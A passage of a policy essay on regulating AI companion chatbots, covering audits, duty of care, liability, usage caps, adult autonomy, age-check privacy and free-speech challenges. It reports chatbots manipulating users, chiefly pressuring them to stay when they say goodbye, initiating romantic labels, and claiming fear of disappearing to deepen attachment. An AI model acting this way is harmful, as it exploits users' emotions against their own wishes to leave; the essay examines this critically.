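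A more useful report would give the share of users who saw a break reminder, the share who stopped within five minutes, and the distribution of daily and nightly use by age. The shares should cover all users, unlike Instagram's 90% figure for Take a Break, which left out everyone who had never set it. No trial shows that publishing such figures reduces harm, but they would at least let outsiders see whether the tools have any effect.

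Someone also has to check the figures. Meta's settlement with the states gives an independent auditor data on how its pauses perform, and a chatbot law could copy that arrangement. China's measures require audits only of how companies handle minors' personal information, and let a company do the audit itself. Even an outside audit may be unreliable if the company chooses a friendly auditor or decides which records the auditor may see. The auditor needs to be able to draw its own sample of accounts and rerun the company's evaluations.

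Outside testers need internal records too. Without them, the Youth AI Safety Institute couldn't tell whether the new teenage settings or a new model had changed ChatGPT's answers.

### A duty of care

Any list of banned features will leave something out, and companies can change a chatbot faster than legislators can amend a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants a duty of care as well. Companies would have to guard against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. They would use the evaluations and published results to show that they had taken reasonable care. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke compares this approach to the safety rules for children's toys.

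The comparison works well for the principle that a manufacturer should check its product before a child gets it, but less well for measurement. An inspector can pull on a teddy bear's eye to see whether it comes off, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot will displace a teenager's friends over six months.

That could let a company meet the duty with paperwork. It could hire consultants, write a long risk assessment, add a break reminder and tell a court that these steps were reasonable care. The Dutch gambling law mentioned earlier shows how little such a duty can require, since it obliges companies to help players take responsibility for themselves. A chatbot law could prevent this by stating that advice to the user doesn't count as a precaution if the company could reasonably have changed the design. American courts already treat warnings much the same way in product cases.

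There is no direct evidence yet that a statutory duty of care makes chatbots safer. The main argument for it is that it would cover harmful features nobody had thought of when the law passed, provided the company could have foreseen the harm. But the proposal protects only minors, and several of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI were adults.

### Product liability

Liability determines who pays when something goes wrong, and is separate from a company's duty to behave with care. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat chatbots as products and set standards of liability for harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote it with the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, and legislators have introduced versions in several states.

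The bill would settle a question that the judge in Garcia's case answered only for part of the app and only early in the case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage.

EPIC's bill would also ban companies from training chatbots on what minors type, and would require adults' consent to train on what they type. The ban could make it harder to optimise a chatbot using teenagers' reactions. The consent rule is easier to satisfy, since most adults will tap "agree" when they open an account.

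Companies can avoid this liability in practice by shifting it back to users through their terms of use, sending disputes to arbitration or, like Character.AI, selling the business free of claims. New York's S. 9051-B addresses the first of these by voiding any contract term that shifts liability to users in exchange for access. That is probably the most direct attack on individual-responsibility framing in any of these texts. However, a family would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

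Tracking design changes and injuries together would be a better test of whether liability works than counting successful claims, because very few claims would succeed if products were safe or if the standard of proof were impossible to meet. So far there is little evidence that liability works beyond the timing of the protections that Character.AI and OpenAI added while facing lawsuits.

### Thirty visits of four minutes

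Suppose a 16-year-old opens a companion chatbot every half hour from 8 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. and stays four minutes each time. That makes 30 visits and two hours of use. Assume the company knows the user's age.

| Rule | What happens | Use it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder after two or three hours of continuous use | It never appears, because no visit lasts longer than four minutes | None |
| New York's notice at the start of use | It can appear once, on the first visit | Probably none |
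| Daily cap of two hours | The app closes as the 30th visit ends | None |
| Daily cap of one hour | The app closes after the 15th visit, just after 3 p.m. | Up to 60 minutes |
| Ban on farewell pressure | The chatbot must let the user go after each goodbye | About three and a half minutes |

The estimate for farewells is generous. In the records that De Freitas and colleagues studied, people said goodbye in at most 23.2% of conversations, which would be about seven of these 30 visits. If the chatbot answered 37.4% of those goodbyes manipulatively, the average for five of the apps they tested, the user would get two or three such replies a day. The most effective reply delayed people by 82 seconds. The ban would still be worth having, because nobody should have to argue with a chatbot to leave. But it applies only to the end of a visit, so it wouldn't address this user's problem of returning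 for another.

Only the one-hour cap clearly covers the pattern, but it would also shut out a teenager who opened the chatbot 30 times to check French vocabulary. A two-hour cap, as in Meta's settlement, would have no effect unless the user opened the chatbot a 31st time.

China's measures might apply to this user in another way. If the company noticed signs of excessive dependence, it would have to show a pop-up stating that the conversation comes from an AI, however long the visit was. Signs of dependence are the right trigger, but the measures then rely on a notice. A duty of care would allow a better response, such as switching off the chatbot's unprompted messages or training it to stop inviting the user back.

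No law described here relies on visit counts. A company can easily count visits from its own records, but the count wouldn't show whether a teenager was practising French or couldn't get through half an hour without the chatbot. To find out, the company would have to look at what the conversations were for, or ask the teenager.

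## The case for leaving control with adult users

To find out why someone opens a chatbot 30 times a day, a company has to read the person's conversations or ask, and an adult could reasonably say that the reason is none of the company's business.

OpenAI's chief executive has defended leaving control with adult users. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) describes three principles that he admits conflict: privacy, freedom for adults and safety for teenagers. He says ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should if an adult asks, and that it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI's internal phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults".

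Altman went further a month later, announcing that ChatGPT would have more personality and eventually produce erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Stocktwits' *ChatGPT To Get Kinky?* quotes his complaint that OpenAI's caution had made the product less enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He said the new version would act more like a human "only if you want it, not because we are usage maxxing".

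OpenAI shelved the erotica in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports. A spokesperson told Axios that the company still believed in the principle, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI stands to gain from more use, so Altman isn't a neutral advocate, but the argument doesn't depend on him.

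### What adults say they gain

Adults are free to spend their evenings in ways other people find odd, and outsiders are poor judges of how valuable that time is. A record of three hours of chatbot use a night doesn't show whether a woman is working through a bereavement or avoiding her husband.

Some people with AI partners report large benefits. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of them. Six said the companion met emotional needs that their social circle didn't, five valued a place free of judgement, and three said it had helped them process trauma. One called the relationship the most healing of their life. Six of the 13 also had human partners, and some said the companion helped them be more present for other people.

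These are volunteers from companion communities and TikTok, so they can't show how often such relationships go well. In the French trial, by contrast, people assigned to chat with AI became lonelier on average. But that average doesn't show that any one of the 13 is wrong about their own life, and no researcher had assigned them to chat.

The best reply to the case for leaving control with adult users is that a choice deserves less deference when the product is tuned to influence it. None of the 13 people had set out to find a romantic partner. Several first used the chatbot for job applications or creative writing, and in some cases the chatbot was the first to use a word like "wife" or "boyfriend". Some chatbots said they were afraid of disappearing, which often strengthened the bond.

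*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026), an interview study of 20 long-term AI companion users, found that recognising a risk didn't lead them to stop. One described being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and added, "I am not blind." A defender of adult choice could call that an informed decision, while a critic could argue that the person no longer controls it.

Influencing people's choices doesn't by itself mean they haven't chosen. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers and restaurants add butter, but readers and diners still choose for themselves. People may not plan to fall in love with an AI companion, but they rarely plan to fall in love with other humans either. Influence becomes a reason to interfere when it makes people do what they themselves don't want, as when users in the farewell experiments kept repeating that they were leaving. That supports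 a rule against the technique that kept them in the conversation, but not a rule against having a companion.

### What safeguards cost in privacy

A company that treats distressed or young users differently has to find out who they are. Altman wants conversations with AI to have the kind of legal protection that conversations with doctors and lawyers have. But he also says that automated systems will look for serious misuse, and that people may review the most serious cases.

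Age checks affect many adults even if the system rarely errs. If a chatbot with 900 million adult users wrongly classifies 2% of them as teenagers, 18 million adults must prove their age or accept the teenage version. *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026) reports that California's newest laws extend these checks to chatbots.

Identity documents submitted for age checks can leak. Masnick, in *Age assurance stories*, describes a breach revealed in September 2026 that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. Hackers had watched scans arrive at one identity-checking company for more than a year. OpenAI's contractor deletes documents within seven days, which limits how much a thief can take at once but wouldn't stop one who copies each scan as it arrives. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, adds that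 even zero-knowledge proofs, which let an app confirm that someone is old enough without learning who they are, need an identity check earlier in the process.

Conversations can reveal more about a person than a licence does. Character.AI's chatbot told users that it was "a safe, confidential space", according to a government filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). State attorneys general say the data in the company's bankruptcy sale includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

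That case is weaker evidence against safeguards than it looks, because Character.AI could have kept the chats without monitoring anyone for distress. But with monitoring, such a sale would also include labels showing which users had seemed suicidal or dependent.

Several duties apply to everyone, so a company can meet them without knowing anything about the person typing. It can let users leave when they say goodbye, message users first only if they have asked for it, and test a model before launch. A model also has to read a message to answer it, so it can respond well to distress without storing a flag or alerting anyone. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version of ChatGPT proves OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults as well. It does prove that, but whether OpenAI should do so is a harder question, because the teenage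 version also bars romance, which many adults want.

Duties that apply to all users don't help with limits meant only for children. A company that doesn't check ages must either give children the adult version or give adults the children's version. The case for user control usually presents privacy and adult freedom together, but here they conflict. Altman accepts identity checks in some cases as "a privacy compromise" worth making.

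### Where people go instead

Adults can switch to another chatbot if one refuses their request. Nolan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that rivals including xAI had already introduced more explicit material when Altman announced his plans for erotica. In Lee and colleagues' study, some users moved a companion to another company's model after ChatGPT's guardrails changed its behaviour, and some praised Grok for having fewer guardrails. If one of these users later has a crisis, they may be using the model least equipped to respond.

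Rules that cover every large service leave users fewer alternatives to switch to. In the *JAMA* estimate, a two-hour limit reached eight times as many teenagers when it covered five platforms as when it covered only Meta's apps.

China has since provided a partial test with AI companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote about the national rules that took effect in July. Several large companies withdrew or restricted user-created characters, while others carried on with adjustments. Some users moved their companions to the remaining services, and a few said goodbye and stopped. Others rebuilt their companions through paid access to a model or on their own machines, though one person who was advised to rebuild at home replied that they had no computer.

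Wide coverage evidently made moving harder without preventing it. The study can't show how many people took each route, but the most attached users have the strongest reason to persist. No law can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Moving could also be painful, and one user said the transferred companion behaved so differently that it felt like losing a lover a second time.

Whether a rule drives users to other apps also depends on what it takes away. People will go to great trouble to keep a character they love, but hardly anyone would switch apps to find one that pressures them to stay when they try to end a conversation. Banning that pressure would therefore probably drive away almost nobody.

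Some people can't easily leave, which weakens the assumption that dissatisfied adults will go elsewhere. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that users protesting the loss of GPT-4o saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system and also relied on ChatGPT for work and study, which left protest as their only option.

### Rules about speech

Safeguards also face an objection under American law that has little to do with whether they work. Adults have a right to hear lawful speech, and a company may have a right to refuse to repeat the government's messages. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has used both arguments against social media laws.

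In November 2026 NetChoice even sued New York over mandatory mental health warnings on social media, which *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls "state-scripted". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado. A compulsory break reminder on a chatbot could face the same challenge, so the least demanding measures aren't necessarily the safest in court. A plain fact, such as a statement that the chatbot is an AI, should be easier to defend than a disputed claim about health.

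Legislators can reply that they are regulating a product's design, not anyone's viewpoint. In August 2026 a judge accepted a similar argument for California's law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge held that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech.

A federal judge thought NetChoice would probably win its free speech challenge to Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, even though the limit favours no viewpoint, according to Kalau's *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (2026). In Nebraska, a judge blocked age checks and parental consent but let a dashboard for parents stand, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). But an appeals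 court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors, a decision that Masnick and Gellis attribute to moral panic in *Netchoice stories*.

These cases concern feeds and children, and several of the rulings are preliminary. Rules for adults would probably be harder to defend in court. Chatbots also make design hard to separate from speech, because much of a chatbot's design consists of what it writes. A law against writing "I missed you" would regulate a sentence rather than a function, such as the way users end a chat. The judge in Garcia's case never decided whether a chatbot's output is speech, so legislators who want a rule to survive a court challenge would do better to start with exits, defaults and unprompted messages than with flattery.

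### What users want from safeguards

Companion users don't generally ask companies to leave them alone. The people Eom and colleagues interviewed accepted intervention over suicide, and several supported age limits, but many opposed safeguards that changed the companion's personality. One interviewee objected to OpenAI's use of an outside company for identity checks, and another, who worked with teenagers, expected them to get around any check.

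OpenAI sends sensitive conversations to a different model, which requires nothing from the user, an advantage noted earlier. But one participant noticed the change of tone and a blue badge on the reply, and said, "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini because they don't change the conversation. However, people find this kind of message the easiest to ignore, so it may offer users the least protection.

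The Chinese users whom Yuan and colleagues studied proposed stronger protection for minors, time reminders, longer notice of closures, a way to appeal and full copies of their conversations. Some would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable fee to keep their companions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found similar demands for consent and the right to opt out among defenders of GPT-4o. Some ChatGPT users want firmer measures, and *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) records calls for usage caps and a setting that shows how agreeable the chatbot will be.

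In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026), 17 Americans in their early twenties designed chatbots for coping with emotions. Some wanted help that shrank as their skills grew, and one suggested that the AI stop answering a question it had been asked too often. The researchers had partly prompted these ideas, because the scenario already described a chatbot meant to make the user "need it less over time". Participants also complained of having to explain their triggers in advance and argue with bad answers while upset, which is another form of the burden of self-control.

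Most of these people still use chatbots, and many came from online groups devoted to chatbots. People who quit after a bad experience, and families who watched someone withdraw, might want stricter rules. The fact that people want time reminders also doesn't show that reminders work.

### Minors, adults in crisis and other adults

The argument for adult control doesn't cover children, and few of its defenders say it does. Altman puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. One of Eom's participants explained that an adult can recognise when a conversation is becoming inappropriate and steer away, while a child may not understand what they are seeing.

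Altman also says that OpenAI will treat people in a mental health crisis "very differently", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. Intervention is easier to justify in a crisis because it can be brief and the possible loss is permanent. But crises come and go, so someone who needs a different answer during one shouldn't still have a restricted account months later.

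The third group is everyone else, including contented users and the participant who said "I am not blind". That participant is not a child or in an emergency, and has not asked anyone to step in. Overriding their choice would be hard to defend, but making sure the company isn't working against it would be much easier. The four questions about control, knowledge, gain and cost help to distinguish these two kinds of intervention. For example, two companion apps might charge the same price, but one has honest settings and the other pressures users to stay.

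| Question | Companion with honest settings | Companion that pressures users |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the feature? | Mostly the user, who sets its warmth and memory and decides whether it may write first | The company, which offers no setting for its replies to goodbyes |
| Who knows the risk? | Both, because the company publishes how its heavy users fare | The company, if anyone |
| Who gains from use? | Both, though the company still profits from renewals | The company gains even from minutes the user didn't want to spend |
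| Who bears the cost when self-control fails? | The user, who can leave with a copy of the conversations | The user, who would lose the companion by leaving |

It is fair to leave an adult responsible for a late night on the first app. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend similar controls, including the power to correct, pause, transfer or end what a companion has stored about the relationship. The app could still do harm if a user turned up the warmth and stopped seeing friends. Its defaults would also matter a great deal.

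With the second app, the user chose a companion but not the tactics that keep them there, so the original choice doesn't excuse the company. A harder case is an adult who deliberately switches on a jealous character that begs them not to go, because they enjoy the drama. Banning such replies would take away something they knowingly chose. A keyword that always ends the conversation immediately would let them keep the character and still leave when they want to.
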